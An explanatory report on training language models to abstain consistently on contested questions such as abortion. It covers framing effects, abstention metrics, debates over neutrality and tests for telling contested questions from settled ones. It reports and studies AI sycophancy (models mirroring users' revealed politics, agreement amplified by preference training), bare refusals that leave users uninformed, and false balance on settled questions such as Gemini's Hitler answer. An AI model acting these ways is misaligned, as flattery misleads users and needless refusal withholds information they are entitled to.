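# Training language models to abstain consistently on contested questions

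## What it means to abstain on a contested question

A contested question is a question of value or policy on which informed, reasonable people disagree and which evidence alone does not settle. Whether abortion should be legal is a standard example. A language model abstains on such a question when it gives no verdict of its own but still offers the user facts and arguments.

Some developers want roughly this behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company's Claude models should behave, says that by default they should give balanced information on political questions, be factually accurate, not volunteer political opinions, and make the best case for most viewpoints when asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change that default. The wording covers unsolicited opinions, and it is harder to decide how a model should respond when a user directly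 asks for its opinion.

The same question can reach a model in many forms. The table puts it in five, with answers that an inconsistent model might give.

| Wording | Question | Possible answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Should abortion be legal? | Main arguments on each side, current law, no verdict | Abstains |
| Negated | Should abortion not be legal? | "No, it should stay legal, within limits." | Takes a side |
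| Loaded towards legality | Should politicians be allowed to force women to stay pregnant? | "No. That decision belongs to the woman." | Takes a side |
| Loaded towards restriction | Should doctors be allowed to kill unborn children? | Notes that the wording is disputed, gives both cases, no verdict | Abstains |
| Forced choice | Just say yes or no: should abortion be legal? | "Yes." | Takes a side |

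Someone who tried only the neutral wording would conclude that this model stays out of the argument.

The answers are invented, but published tests show the same weaknesses. In the moral dilemmas of *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), open-source models endorsed an action 24% of the time when the prompt framed it as something a person should do, and 77% of the time when the prompt framed it as something the person should not do. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models matched pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms flipped the answer to the opposite side in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed commercial ones. The open-weight models flipped more often when they had to pick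 a point on a five-point scale (24.0% of pairs) than when they could write freely (9.8%). Both studies measured which side a model took, so neither gives an abstention rate.

### Kinds of framing

A framing is anything that can vary while the underlying question stays the same, including vocabulary, negation, answer format, paraphrase, language and point of view. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 political issues with several styles of prompt, and the stance stayed the same in only 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) covers 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 37.9% of them, the models' verdict stayed the same after small edits to the text but changed when the story was told from a different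 point of view.

Framing includes what the prompt reveals about the user. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues put a short biography of the user before an unchanged question, a self-described liberal got more liberal answers and a self-described conservative got more conservative ones. This shift towards the user's revealed view is called mirroring.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) combines several of these kinds. The company wrote questions on 100 topics in five versions each, from "liberal charged" through neutral to "conservative charged". By its standard, a model may echo the user's tone, but its reasoning, coverage and facts should stay the same whatever the question's slant.

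Some changes to a prompt alter the request itself, not just its framing. "Write an essay arguing that immigration harms the economy" is an advocacy request, which asks for help with one side's case and not for the model's own verdict. The labelling guide in *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) has a useful test: a prompt leans if a cooperative chatbot would produce one-sided content by doing just what the prompt asks. The essay request leans by this test, and so does "Tell me about the climate hoax", because of the loaded word "hoax". A weary request to explain the immigration debate does not lean, because expressing emotion isn't the same as taking a stance.

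Abstaining is harder to define when a question presupposes a contested claim. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked how immigration depresses wages and how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits. They acknowledge that the answers may differ because the questions differ. A good answer to either question includes checking its premise against the evidence.

### Four responses that look alike

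When a user asks about abortion, a model abstains if it sets out the arguments from bodily autonomy and from the moral status of the fetus, explains the law, and stops there. If it replies that it cannot discuss the subject, it is refusing, and the user learns nothing. If it answers that both sides have real merit and that the law should allow abortion early in pregnancy and restrict it later, it is not abstaining, because a compromise is still a position. It also takes a position if it concludes that on balance abortion should be legal, even if it first spends a paragraph on how personal the matter is and how much people disagree.

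Researchers classify answers to contested questions differently. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six assistants and sorted the answers into three classes. An answer takes a position if the model presents a view as its own, even if that view is "I think both sides have real merit". An answer "asserts a default" if it states one side as simply correct. Everything else is a "refusal", including an answer that describes the sides at length and endorses neither, so this class includes what this report calls abstention. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), which covers political writing tasks around Sweden's 2026 election, uses five stance labels with "neutral/ambivalent" as the midpoint and counts refusal as a separate sixth outcome. A balanced answer with no verdict would probably count as neutral there and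 as a refusal in Timoneda's scheme, so the two refusal rates are not comparable.

An answer can withhold a verdict and still favor one side. OpenAI scores "personal political expression", where the model presents an opinion as its own, separately from "asymmetric coverage", where it dwells on one side without being asked to. Political refusals are a third category with its own score.

Abstaining on a contested question means taking no position, including a centrist one. A centrist view of abortion commits the speaker to a particular compromise, which people on both sides reject. Abstention is easy to confuse with centrism when a study has to place every answer on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Because centrism is itself a position, Timoneda leaves abstentions off the scale in the main analysis, and also shows the effect of including them. If abstentions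 count as 5, an assistant that never takes a side, one that always endorses the middle, and one that tells liberals 10 and conservatives 0 can all average 5.

One tested system, DeepSeek V4 Flash, comes close to this. It took no position in 76% of its abortion answers. In the rest, its average stance ranged from 0.09 for strongly conservative users to 8.21 for users further along the range. Scoring the 76% as fives would make the system look moderate.

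### Values, knowledge and questions without answers

Most research on abstention is about getting a model to admit that it does not know something, rather than about contested questions. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao et al., 2024) surveys that research and proposes a scheme that covers both cases. It uses "abstention" for any refusal to answer, from "I don't know" to a safety warning. Of the five forms it lists, the one relevant here is giving several perspectives without stating a preference.

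Their scheme has three parts, each a score between 0 and 1 for a query x and a possible answer y:

- a(x), answerability: whether anyone could answer the query as it stands. An ambiguous or incomplete question scores low.
- c(x, y), confidence: how sure the model is that the answer is correct.
- h(x) and h(x, y), human values: whether the query, and then the answer, fit with human values. Wen and colleagues place requests for the model's personal opinions here, alongside threats to safety, privacy and fairness.

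A function r(x, y) gives the degree of abstention. It equals 1 (full abstention) if any score is 0, and 0 if every score is 1. In all other cases, the system's designer chooses how to combine the scores.

"Should abortion be legal?" is unambiguous and complete, and a model may assign high confidence to "yes", so only the human-values score gives a reason to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also separates "subjective" questions, whose answer depends on personal viewpoint, from questions whose answer nobody knows. The models tested generally coped with unknown answers but struggled with the other types, including subjective questions. Those results are now out of date, but they are a reason not to assume that a model that abstains on one kind of question will also abstain on the other.

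When a model may lack the knowledge to answer, a common method is to set a confidence threshold, so that the model answers only if the estimated probability of being right is high enough. Wen and colleagues remark that questions about human values are hard to model this way. A confidence score has to be calibrated against an answer key, which a contested question lacks. The score would instead reflect how firmly training has pushed the model towards one reply. A model that replies "yes" 99 times in 100 would look confident and pass the threshold. Raising the threshold would mostly block factual answers about which the model was rightly a little unsure.

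Results from Macmillan-Scott and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they repeated identical multiple-choice prompts five times, all but one of the models gave contradictory answers in at most 8.7% of cases. But changing loaded terms reversed the open-weight models' answers in 24.0% of multiple-choice pairs. A model can answer each wording consistently and still give opposite answers to the two wordings, so a confidence score based on repetition would miss the problem.

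### The target

A question q can be framed in several ways. For each framing f, the abstention rate p(f) is the share of responses in which the model abstains.

1. p(f) is high for every f.
2. The abstention gap, max p(f) − min p(f), is close to zero.

Suppose the model in the table abstains in 97% of its answers to the neutral wording, 60% to the negated one, 45% and 90% to the two loaded ones, and 20% to the forced choice. Its average is about 62%, and its gap is 77 percentage points. Readers could not tell from the average alone that one short instruction removes most of the abstention.

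The gap alone is not enough either, because a model can be perfectly consistent without ever abstaining. A model that tells everyone abortion should be legal, however they ask, has p(f) = 0 under every framing and a gap of zero. Timoneda calls this a "fixed position", and it is the right behaviour on a settled question, where strong evidence or a near-universal moral norm supports one answer. A model that refuses to discuss abortion at all also has p(f) = 0 throughout and a gap of zero, because a bare refusal does not count as an abstention. If the lowest p(f) is high, the gap has to be small, so the minimum is the main measure. The gap shows how much of a shortfall in the minimum comes from framing.

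Timoneda's abortion results show the range among assistants in mid-2026, with the user's revealed politics as the framing. Google's Gemma 4 took no position in any of its 900 answers, so its gap was zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 held back in only 7%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 held back in 92% overall, which sounds close to the target, but the rate was 100% for users who had revealed nothing and about 65% for strongly conservative ones. That is a gap of some 35 points. (These rates count bare refusals too, and an audit has to allow for sampling error.)

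### How training can teach a model to agree

In pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, where developers train the model on example prompts with good answers. The model then learns from human preferences: people compare several answers to the same prompt, developers fit a reward model that predicts which answers people will prefer, and they adjust the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut, uses the comparisons without a separate reward model.

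After training, a developer can still steer the model with a system prompt, which is standing instructions given before the conversation begins. To check the result over thousands of answers, researchers use an LLM judge, a second language model that classifies or scores the first one's output. Judges make mistakes, so careful studies compare their labels with human ones. The judge in *AbstentionBench* reached 88% accuracy against human labels.

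Preference training can produce sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters tend to favour answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score agreement higher, and optimization then amplifies it. In their idealized version, training multiplies the probability of each answer y by exp(β·r(y)) and rescales, where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average exp(β·r) than other answers. For example, if a model agrees with its user half the time before this training, and agreement gets a reward of 1 and everything else 0, it agrees 73% of the time at β = 1 and 88% at β = 2.

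On contested questions, this bias favours whichever side the user is on. Shapira and colleagues point out that it can be present in prompts from both camps, so balancing a dataset between the camps does not cancel it. An abstaining answer would lose to an agreeing one for either camp's prompts. Their experiments, however, used factual questions, where public reward models favoured agreement with the user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

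Newer evidence suggests that preference training is one of several causes of models' tendency to agree with users. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. For each set, it reported the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The overall margins were small, at 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. They rose to 14.7, 19.6 and 3.3 points for contested moral and interpersonal claims, so the preference for agreement is stronger on the questions where a model might abstain, though its size depends heavily on the dataset. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also caution that agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right.

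*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In the test closest to contested questions, users state their politics or philosophy and ask which side the model supports. One family matched the user 91.8% of the time both before and after preference training, while another rose from 84.8% to 92.0%. This test discards answers without a clear stance, so it cannot measure abstention.

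Preference data can affect a model's sycophancy even when it contains no opinions. Developers often generate the preferred and rejected answers with two different "teacher" models. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that the trained model's sycophancy closely followed the ratio between the two teachers' rates of sycophancy, under DPO and six other methods. A developer who removes political opinions from the preference data may therefore still get a model that mirrors its users' opinions, and the fine-tuning examples need the same scrutiny as the preference data.

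## Deciding whether a model should abstain

Training a model to abstain makes sense only if abstaining is the right response to a contested question, and people disagree about that. Some argue that a system with so many users should not take sides. Others argue that it can't avoid taking sides, or that users deserve a direct answer.

### The case for abstaining

One argument is about influence:

1. A single model talks to a very large number of people.
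2. Those conversations change some people's political opinions.
3. On a contested question, it is bad for one source to push much of the public in the same direction.
4. Giving a verdict is a way of pushing, so the model should not give one.

The first premise is easy to accept. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Andy Hall of Stanford cites a survey he worked on, which estimates that one in five Americans already ask ChatGPT about politics.

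Experiments support the second premise. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed policy proposals and the rest discussed travel. Although nobody had told the models to persuade, 44.0% of the people who discussed US political issues said the conversation had changed their views, and their answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. That average counts movement in either direction and includes the ordinary variation when people answer the same question twice, but views shifted significantly more than in the travel group. In earlier research, models told to persuade have had larger effects.

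*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had people talk about politics with several models. People of every political orientation became more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. The shift reached two percentage points, more than Donald Trump's margin in the popular vote that November.

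The third premise would matter less if different models pushed in different directions, but Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the effects of the six models they tested. When Hall and his coauthors asked Americans to rate answers from the major models of late summer 2025, the raters judged every model except Gemini to be noticeably left-leaning. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) also places the typical model to the left of the median US voter on most issues, though by varying amounts. Switching models may therefore do little to offset the influence on a user.

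The last step of the argument is the weakest. Opinions moved in Hewitt's experiment even though its models, unlike Potter's, were not instructed to include their "own subjective thoughts". Hewitt's comparison group talked about travel, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a verdict from the effect of the arguments around it. A model that abstains will still influence people through the facts and arguments it selects.

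Stray argues that developers should not try to eliminate this influence. Training a model to leave every opinion unchanged would reward it for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever a user was about to change their mind. The influence argument therefore supports withholding verdicts as a precaution, but not aiming for zero influence.

Another argument for abstention is that it protects users' independent judgment. *Polistemics* (2026) starts from the premise that democracy depends on citizens' capacity for independent political judgment, and adds that models act as gatekeepers because they select and compress what citizens read. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) gives a similar reason for even-handedness, that a model that argues more persuasively for one side fails to respect the user's independence. These points support abstention only if people tend to adopt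 a model's verdict without working through the reasons. But people take advice from friends and columnists without losing their independence. Hall suggests that a model differs from a broadcaster because people treat it as an adviser, which may make them more open to its political cues. If he is right, the argument is strongest for users who trust the model most.

The last argument is that settling a moral dispute on the public's behalf requires a public mandate, which a technology company does not have. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* points out that decisions about the principles behind model behaviour fall by default to a small share of the people they affect. Abstaining does not remove this problem, since the company still decides which questions count as contested and which arguments the answer includes. But it does reduce the problem, because a company claims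 less authority when it lists the arguments about abortion than when it tells millions of people which ones should win.

### Objections and replies

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral. Neutrality itself favours some values, such as tolerance and civility, and the middle of the political spectrum is itself a political position. Nobody can reliably check whether an answer is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions behind it are hidden. Training data and human feedback also carry biases, and a model whose answers are balanced on average can still give a slanted one.

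They reply that a model can be more or less neutral, citing the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". An unreachable ideal can still be worth approaching, just as a judge who can't shed every prejudice should still try to set prejudice aside. Abstention also demands less than neutrality. A reader can check whether an answer contains a verdict, even if its choice of arguments is open to dispute.

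Another objection, from Fisher and colleagues, is that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side. *Apolitical Intelligence?* (2023), an audit of an early model for moral questions, makes the related point that having no stance is often a stance. On this view, a model that won't tell a user living under an abortion ban whether the ban is wrong favours the ban. But it would favour a permissive law in the same way, so the effect does not always help one political side. A model that abstains and informs also isn't silent, since it gives the losing side's case as much room as the winning side's. The objection is stronger for new ideas, because a view usually has to be well known before anyone lists it as a side. Hall warns that neutrality can suppress views that challenge prevailing norms.

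Presenting several viewpoints can also make a weak position look stronger than it is. In February 2024, when a user asked whether Elon Musk's tweets or Hitler had done more harm to society, Google's Gemini answered that it was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer, but other models have made the same mistake. Fisher and colleagues tested questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, for which they wanted direct answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its responses. These models are old, but training a model to be balanced naturally leads to this mistake. The remedy is to limit abstention to contested questions, so the test for what counts as contested is very important.

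Some people will see false balance even on a contested question, and no rule will satisfy those who think the question is already settled. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, a study of political answers by Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), one participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers because "there are not two sides of this coin".

Withholding a verdict may also hide a leaning. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), models that gave balanced answers took definite positions when they judged debates. A reader can discount an opinion the model states openly, but a hidden one can shape the model's choice of words and evidence. It helps if developers test for leanings and publish the results, but Fisher and colleagues cite research in which models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

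Finally, people who ask for advice, such as voters stuck between two candidates, get less of it. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a study in which Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask election questions from their own accounts shortly before the 2026 US midterms. Some of the questions were requests for voting advice, and ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to them, according to Tameez's (2026) summary for Nieman Lab, which has the same title.

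Surveys suggest that most people don't mind when a model abstains. In Hall's study, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers they saw as unslanted. But they were rating answers for a survey, not seeking help with a decision of their own, so the surveys may understate what an undecided voter loses from abstention. A model can make up some of the loss by asking which issues matter most to the user and explaining how each candidate's record fits those priorities. The conclusion then depends on the user's values. This comes close to mirroring, however, and is acceptable only if the model would help a user with opposite values just as well.

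### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues turn Raz's idea into eight techniques for approximating neutrality. Some apply to a single answer, some to a whole system, and one to all the systems that people use.

| Level | Technique | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Refusal | The model declines to respond | Users may miss information they need |
| Answer | Avoidance | The model gives related information without answering | A chosen fact can look like an endorsement |
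| Answer | Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable viewpoints | Long answers, false balance, disputes over what is "reasonable" |
| Answer | Output transparency | The model gives a slanted answer and labels the slant | The slanted content can still persuade |
| System | Uniform neutrality | The model responds in the same way whoever asks | No tailoring to the user |
| System | Reflective neutrality | The model matches each user's own bias | It can reinforce that bias |
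| System | System transparency | The developer documents the model's biases and their sources | The biases remain |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Models with different biases coexist | Contradictory answers, and more room for unsafe models |

Abstention with information is closest to reasonable pluralism. Training a model to abstain consistently adds uniform neutrality, which Fisher and colleagues write as M(x|K) ≈ M(x|L), where x is the question, K and L are two sets of information about the user or setting, and M is the model's response. Like a small abstention gap, this condition shows only that a model is consistent, so a model that takes the same side with everyone also meets it.

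They compare the techniques on utility, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what they get. No technique does well on all five. Uniform neutrality comes closest, falling short only on user agency. Reflective neutrality, another name for mirroring, does well on user agency but badly on fairness.

Both count as approximations of neutrality, yet they require opposite behaviour when a liberal and a conservative ask the same question. Raz's point about degrees therefore helps a developer only after they have decided what the model should be neutral about, such as the arguments or the users. For a model that should abstain consistently, the natural choice is to be neutral about the arguments and treat them the same way for every user, which rules out mirroring.

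### Four policies for one question

A developer could have a model abstain while still informing the user, or give it one stable position that it discloses. Two less familiar options are to have the model choose the answer that opposing groups approve of equally, or follow the decisions of a citizens' assembly.

#### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposed the third policy under the name "maximum equal approval". Under this policy, the best answer to a controversial question is the one that the same percentage of people on each side would say fairly includes their perspective, with that percentage as high as possible. He compares it to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy.

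Stray and colleagues later gave it a formal definition. For a prompt x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the approval scores from the two sides. First, discard every answer that another answer beats with one side without losing approval from the other. The answers that remain form the Pareto frontier, P(x). From these, choose the answer with the smallest gap between the sides:

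y* = argmin over y in P(x) of |s₁(x, y) − s₂(x, y)|

Suppose people rate three answers to "Should abortion be legal?" A one-sided case for legality scores 0.80 with supporters and 0.35 with opponents. An answer that gives both cases scores 0.68 with supporters and 0.64 with opponents, and a bare refusal scores 0.40 with both. The first step eliminates the refusal because both sides prefer the balanced answer, even though the refusal has no gap between the two sides' scores. The balanced answer then wins because its gap is 0.04, compared with 0.45 for the one-sided case.

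Stray and colleagues tested the definition with 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, using prompts from Reddit. Participants rated the default answers of five models, plus three kinds of answer that GPT 5.4 was instructed to write: one for each side, and a balanced one. The balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence about trade-offs and reasonable disagreement, so it was an abstention with information. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.68 with the more conservative side and 0.69 with the more liberal one. Answers that argued a side's own case scored 0.74 and 0.75 with those sides, respectively. GPT's default answers scored less evenly, at 0.60 and 0.72.

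The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues. On the other 40%, at least one model's default answer came closer. So the policy often leads to abstention but doesn't guarantee it. If both sides liked an answer that recommended a compromise, the definition would select that answer even though it gives a verdict.

On abortion, one of the harder issues, conservatives' approval was 26% lower for a balanced answer than for one that argued their side. Across all issues, the drop was less than 10% for either side. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people disapproving of any answer that includes the other side. Training a model on approval alone would therefore reward it for playing down whatever each side least wants to hear. Stray and colleagues hope that needing approval from both sides will keep answers factual, but they present this as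 a hypothesis.

The choice of survey question also matters. When participants rated whether an answer was fair, rather than whether they approved of it, balance lowered ratings by at most 2% on average. Stray's original definition was closer to the fairness question. But Hall acknowledges, in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, that what users see as neutral may not be correct.

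#### A citizens' assembly

DemocracyNext's *AI governance* proposes that people chosen by lottery to represent the population should help shape how AI develops. In a citizens' assembly, they study an issue, discuss it and look for a position that a large majority can support. In a deliberative poll, a similar method described by Hewitt and colleagues, organizers poll a random, representative sample on an issue, give the participants balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in small groups and question competing experts, and then poll them again.

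An assembly could decide the abortion question itself, and the model would report the result. It could instead decide how models should respond to such questions. This second option fits the argument about authority better, because the assembly would give the developer a mandate that the developer lacks. Both tasks concern values, and *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies can develop sound norms about safety and responsibility but are poorly suited to diagnosing technical incidents.

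*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) is a partial precedent for letting the public set the rules. It trained a model on principles that members of the US public helped to write, but it is wary of claiming democratic legitimacy and calls the work "a small and imperfect part" of what is needed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and democratic publics* argues that deliberation among citizens chosen by lottery has failed in practice, citing Emmanuel Macron's assemblies in France as the main example. Organizers still have to choose the experts and the briefing materials. Opinions also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their study because the relevant information had changed in the few years since the last poll.

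Chatbot conversations are a cheaper substitute for deliberative polls, but they don't have all the same effects. Hewitt and colleagues found that people's opinions tended to move in the same direction after talking to a model as after a deliberative poll. But the poll narrowed the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican by 0.31 points on a 10-point scale, while the conversations left it about the same. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that when models summarize human deliberation, they tend to under-represent minority views.

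#### Where the policies part

The table applies all four policies to the abortion question. The answers and the assembly are invented.

| Policy | "Should abortion be legal?" | "Just say yes or no." |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain and inform | Main arguments, current law, no verdict | Declines to choose and offers a shorter summary |
| Stable, disclosed position | "Yes, within limits", with reasons, the opposing case and a note that this is the model's standing view | "Yes, within limits." |
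| Maximum equal approval | Whichever tested answer has high and even approval, probably a short case for each side | Probably the same, since a bare "yes" or "no" pleases one side |
| Citizens' assembly | "An assembly of 150 citizens voted 62% to 38% for legal abortion in early pregnancy", with the minority's reasons | "The assembly said yes, with limits." |

For the neutral question, abstaining and giving the answer with the most equal approval are likely to produce almost the same text. The abstention stays the same as long as the question is contested, but the answer with the most equal approval can change when public opinion shifts or when researchers survey different people. Polling in Texas, Sweden and Brazil could produce three different answers.

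The stable position and the assembly both give the user a conclusion, but the company that trained the model is responsible for the first and a group of citizens for the second. A user who disagrees with the assembly may reasonably ask why 150 people from another country should have a say. An answer can mention that the assembly voted yes and still abstain, because the vote is a fact, but "Abortion should be legal, because the assembly said so" is a verdict.

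When a user demands a one-word answer, taking a stable position remains almost as helpful, but abstaining becomes less helpful. This creates an incentive for a model to stop abstaining under pressure, which developers have to plan for in training.

### How much a balanced answer contains

When a model abstains, the arguments in its answer matter more, because they are most of what the user gets. Models appear to draw those arguments from a narrow set. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared essays by people and by five models on 195 debate questions from *The New York Times*. A main argument counted as unique if it didn't substantially overlap with any other in the same debate and group. In groups of equal size, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models' arguments.

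One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models typically generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about differences between cultures, religious purification and the futility of trying to control suburban life.

The contrast probably overstates the difference in everyday use. The newspaper invited its contributors, and editors tend to look for people who will say different things. The researchers also chose one representative argument for each model, which omits some of the variety in its answers. And the models were writing essays that argued one point, while a balanced answer sets out several. But the models' supporting points were repetitive too. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of people's supporting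 points were unique, compared with 9.1% of models'. The models' points were also more general and hedged, while people's were more concrete.

Asking for variety helps only partly. When Kim and colleagues told five models to vary their arguments as widely as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments. The five together covered 73.9%, including 98.1% of the arguments made by several people but only 67.8% of those made by only one. Many of the new arguments matched none of the human ones.

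On abortion, a user may therefore get arguments about bodily autonomy on one side and the moral status of the fetus on the other, whichever model they ask. They may never see less familiar arguments, such as a religious freedom argument for legal abortion or a disability rights argument against some abortions. Approval ratings may not fix this, since the automated evaluators in the study, which imitate human preferences, favoured common arguments. Developers can add missing perspectives to the training data, but they must then decide which deserve more weight. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that there is no neutral way to weight perspectives, whether by population, expertise, vulnerability or past exclusion.

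### What a developer must believe

Abstention with information is the right choice only if the developer believes that giving everyone the same verdict would harm the public more than withholding a verdict harms the person asking. The developer must also believe that it can tell contested questions from settled ones, and that the model's arguments are varied enough to help someone decide. The last belief is the most doubtful, because models often repeat one another.

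A developer that gives its model a stable position needs to be confident in that position, or at least confident that users will discount it or hear other views elsewhere. The evidence gives little reason to expect either, since disclosed bias can still persuade people and the major models have tended to lean the same way. A stable position makes more sense for a product that people choose for its views, such as a campaign group's assistant, than for a general-purpose one.

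Maximum equal approval is right if approval from opposing groups is a good sign of fairness, the developer has surveyed the right groups, and people approve of answers that contain unwelcome facts. A developer that doubts this can still survey both sides to check a model that abstains, without letting approval decide what the model says.

A developer that follows a citizens' assembly must believe that a small group of citizens, after a fair process, has authority that the company lacks, including over users who could not have been selected. This is easier to believe when the assembly sets a rule for how one country's models should handle contested questions than when it decides for everyone whether abortion should be legal.

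## Deciding which questions are contested, and writing the rule

A developer that wants its model to abstain on contested questions needs a way to recognise them. Teachers have long faced the same problem. A school may want pupils to debate abortion without hearing the teacher's opinion, but it won't want them to debate whether the Holocaust happened. Philosophers of education have argued over how to tell these two kinds of question apart, and their tests also work for language models.

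### Three tests for a contested question

The simplest test counts a question as contested if the public is divided on it. Anyone with a poll can apply this test, but it makes whether a factual question counts as settled depend on public opinion.

A second test uses expert opinion. It works well for scientific questions, where it is fairly clear who the experts are, but badly for moral ones, where people disagree about whether anyone is an expert.

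The third test is the epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed in 1981 and Michael Hand defended in *What Should We Teach as Controversial?* (2008). By this test, a question is contested if someone who knows the evidence and reasons competently could end up on either side, regardless of how many people hold each view. Hand argues that schools exist partly to teach children to think rationally, and that a teacher who presents a closed question as open teaches them to ignore good reasons.

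The table applies the tests to five questions.

| Question | Is the public divided? | Are experts divided? | Can reasonable people disagree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should abortion be legal? | Yes | Depends on who counts as an expert | Yes |
| Should Catalonia be independent? | Yes in Catalonia, much less in the rest of Spain | No agreed experts | Yes |
| Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Yes in the United States | No | No |
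| What should governments do about warming? | Yes | On some policies | Yes, within limits |
| Was Nazism wrong? | No | No | No |

The tests' results differ most clearly on the cause of global warming. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agree that humans are responsible, but a substantial minority of Americans do not. A model that followed public opinion would present two sides of a question that the evidence has settled.

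On Catalan independence, the result of the opinion test depends on whether the pollster asks Catalans or all Spaniards. Choosing either group means taking a position on who should decide, which is much of what the dispute is about.

On abortion, the result of the expert test depends on who counts as an expert. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of academic philosophers, about 82% accepted or leaned towards the view that first-trimester abortion is permissible, and about 13% took the opposite view, so the question looks nearly settled if philosophers are the experts. A panel of Catholic theologians would settle it the other way.

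All three tests give the same result for Nazism, but the opinion test does so only because of when the poll is taken. A poll in Germany in 1938 might have found divided opinion, or even majority support.

The epistemic criterion gives sensible results in all five cases, but somebody has to decide what reason permits. Hand argued in 2007 that schools should not teach the morality of homosexuality as a controversial issue, because the arguments that it is wrong fail. Many religious parents would deny that these arguments fail. A developer with strong convictions could apply the criterion sincerely and conclude that hardly any question is contested.

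The best approach is probably to use the epistemic criterion as the definition and the other two tests as evidence. Agreement among experts is strong evidence that a factual question is settled. On a question of value, persistent disagreement among careful, informed people suggests that both views are reasonable. A developer can also ask reviewers with opposing politics to sort questions into settled and contested, and treat a moral question as settled only if the reviewers agree or the dissenters' case depends on a factual mistake. This procedure leans towards abstention, so it will sometimes produce false balance. But giving millions of people one side's answer to an open question seems worse, and harder for a company to notice when its staff mostly agree with each other.

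### Splitting a mixed question

Most political questions combine facts and values. To separate them, a developer can ask whether the two sides would still disagree if they agreed on every fact. Whatever disagreement remains is about values, and the model should abstain on that part only.

Climate policy shows how this works. Suppose each policy a has predicted results x₁(a), x₂(a) and so on, such as the cut in emissions and the cost to households. A person gives each result a weight w, according to how much they care about it, and prefers the policy with the highest total:

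V(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + …

The predictions are factual, so the model should report them, with their uncertainty. The weights are values, which the model should leave to the user. Here are three invented policies:

| Policy | Cut in emissions | Yearly cost per household |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | 30% | $400 |
| Subsidies | 20% | $250 |
| Technology mandate | 15% | $450 |

The tax reduces emissions more than the mandate and costs less, so the model can say, without taking a side, that someone who cares only about these two results has no reason to prefer the mandate. Compared with the subsidies, the tax cuts emissions by an extra 10 percentage points and costs $150 more, or $15 a point. Someone should prefer the tax if they think a point is worth more than $15, and the subsidies if they think it is worth less. The model can explain this threshold, but it should not say how much a point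 is worth.

Real policies have many more effects than the table lists, and the choice of which to include can bias the answer. The mandate might look better if the table showed how much poor households pay. A developer can reduce this problem by asking supporters of each policy which effects they would add.

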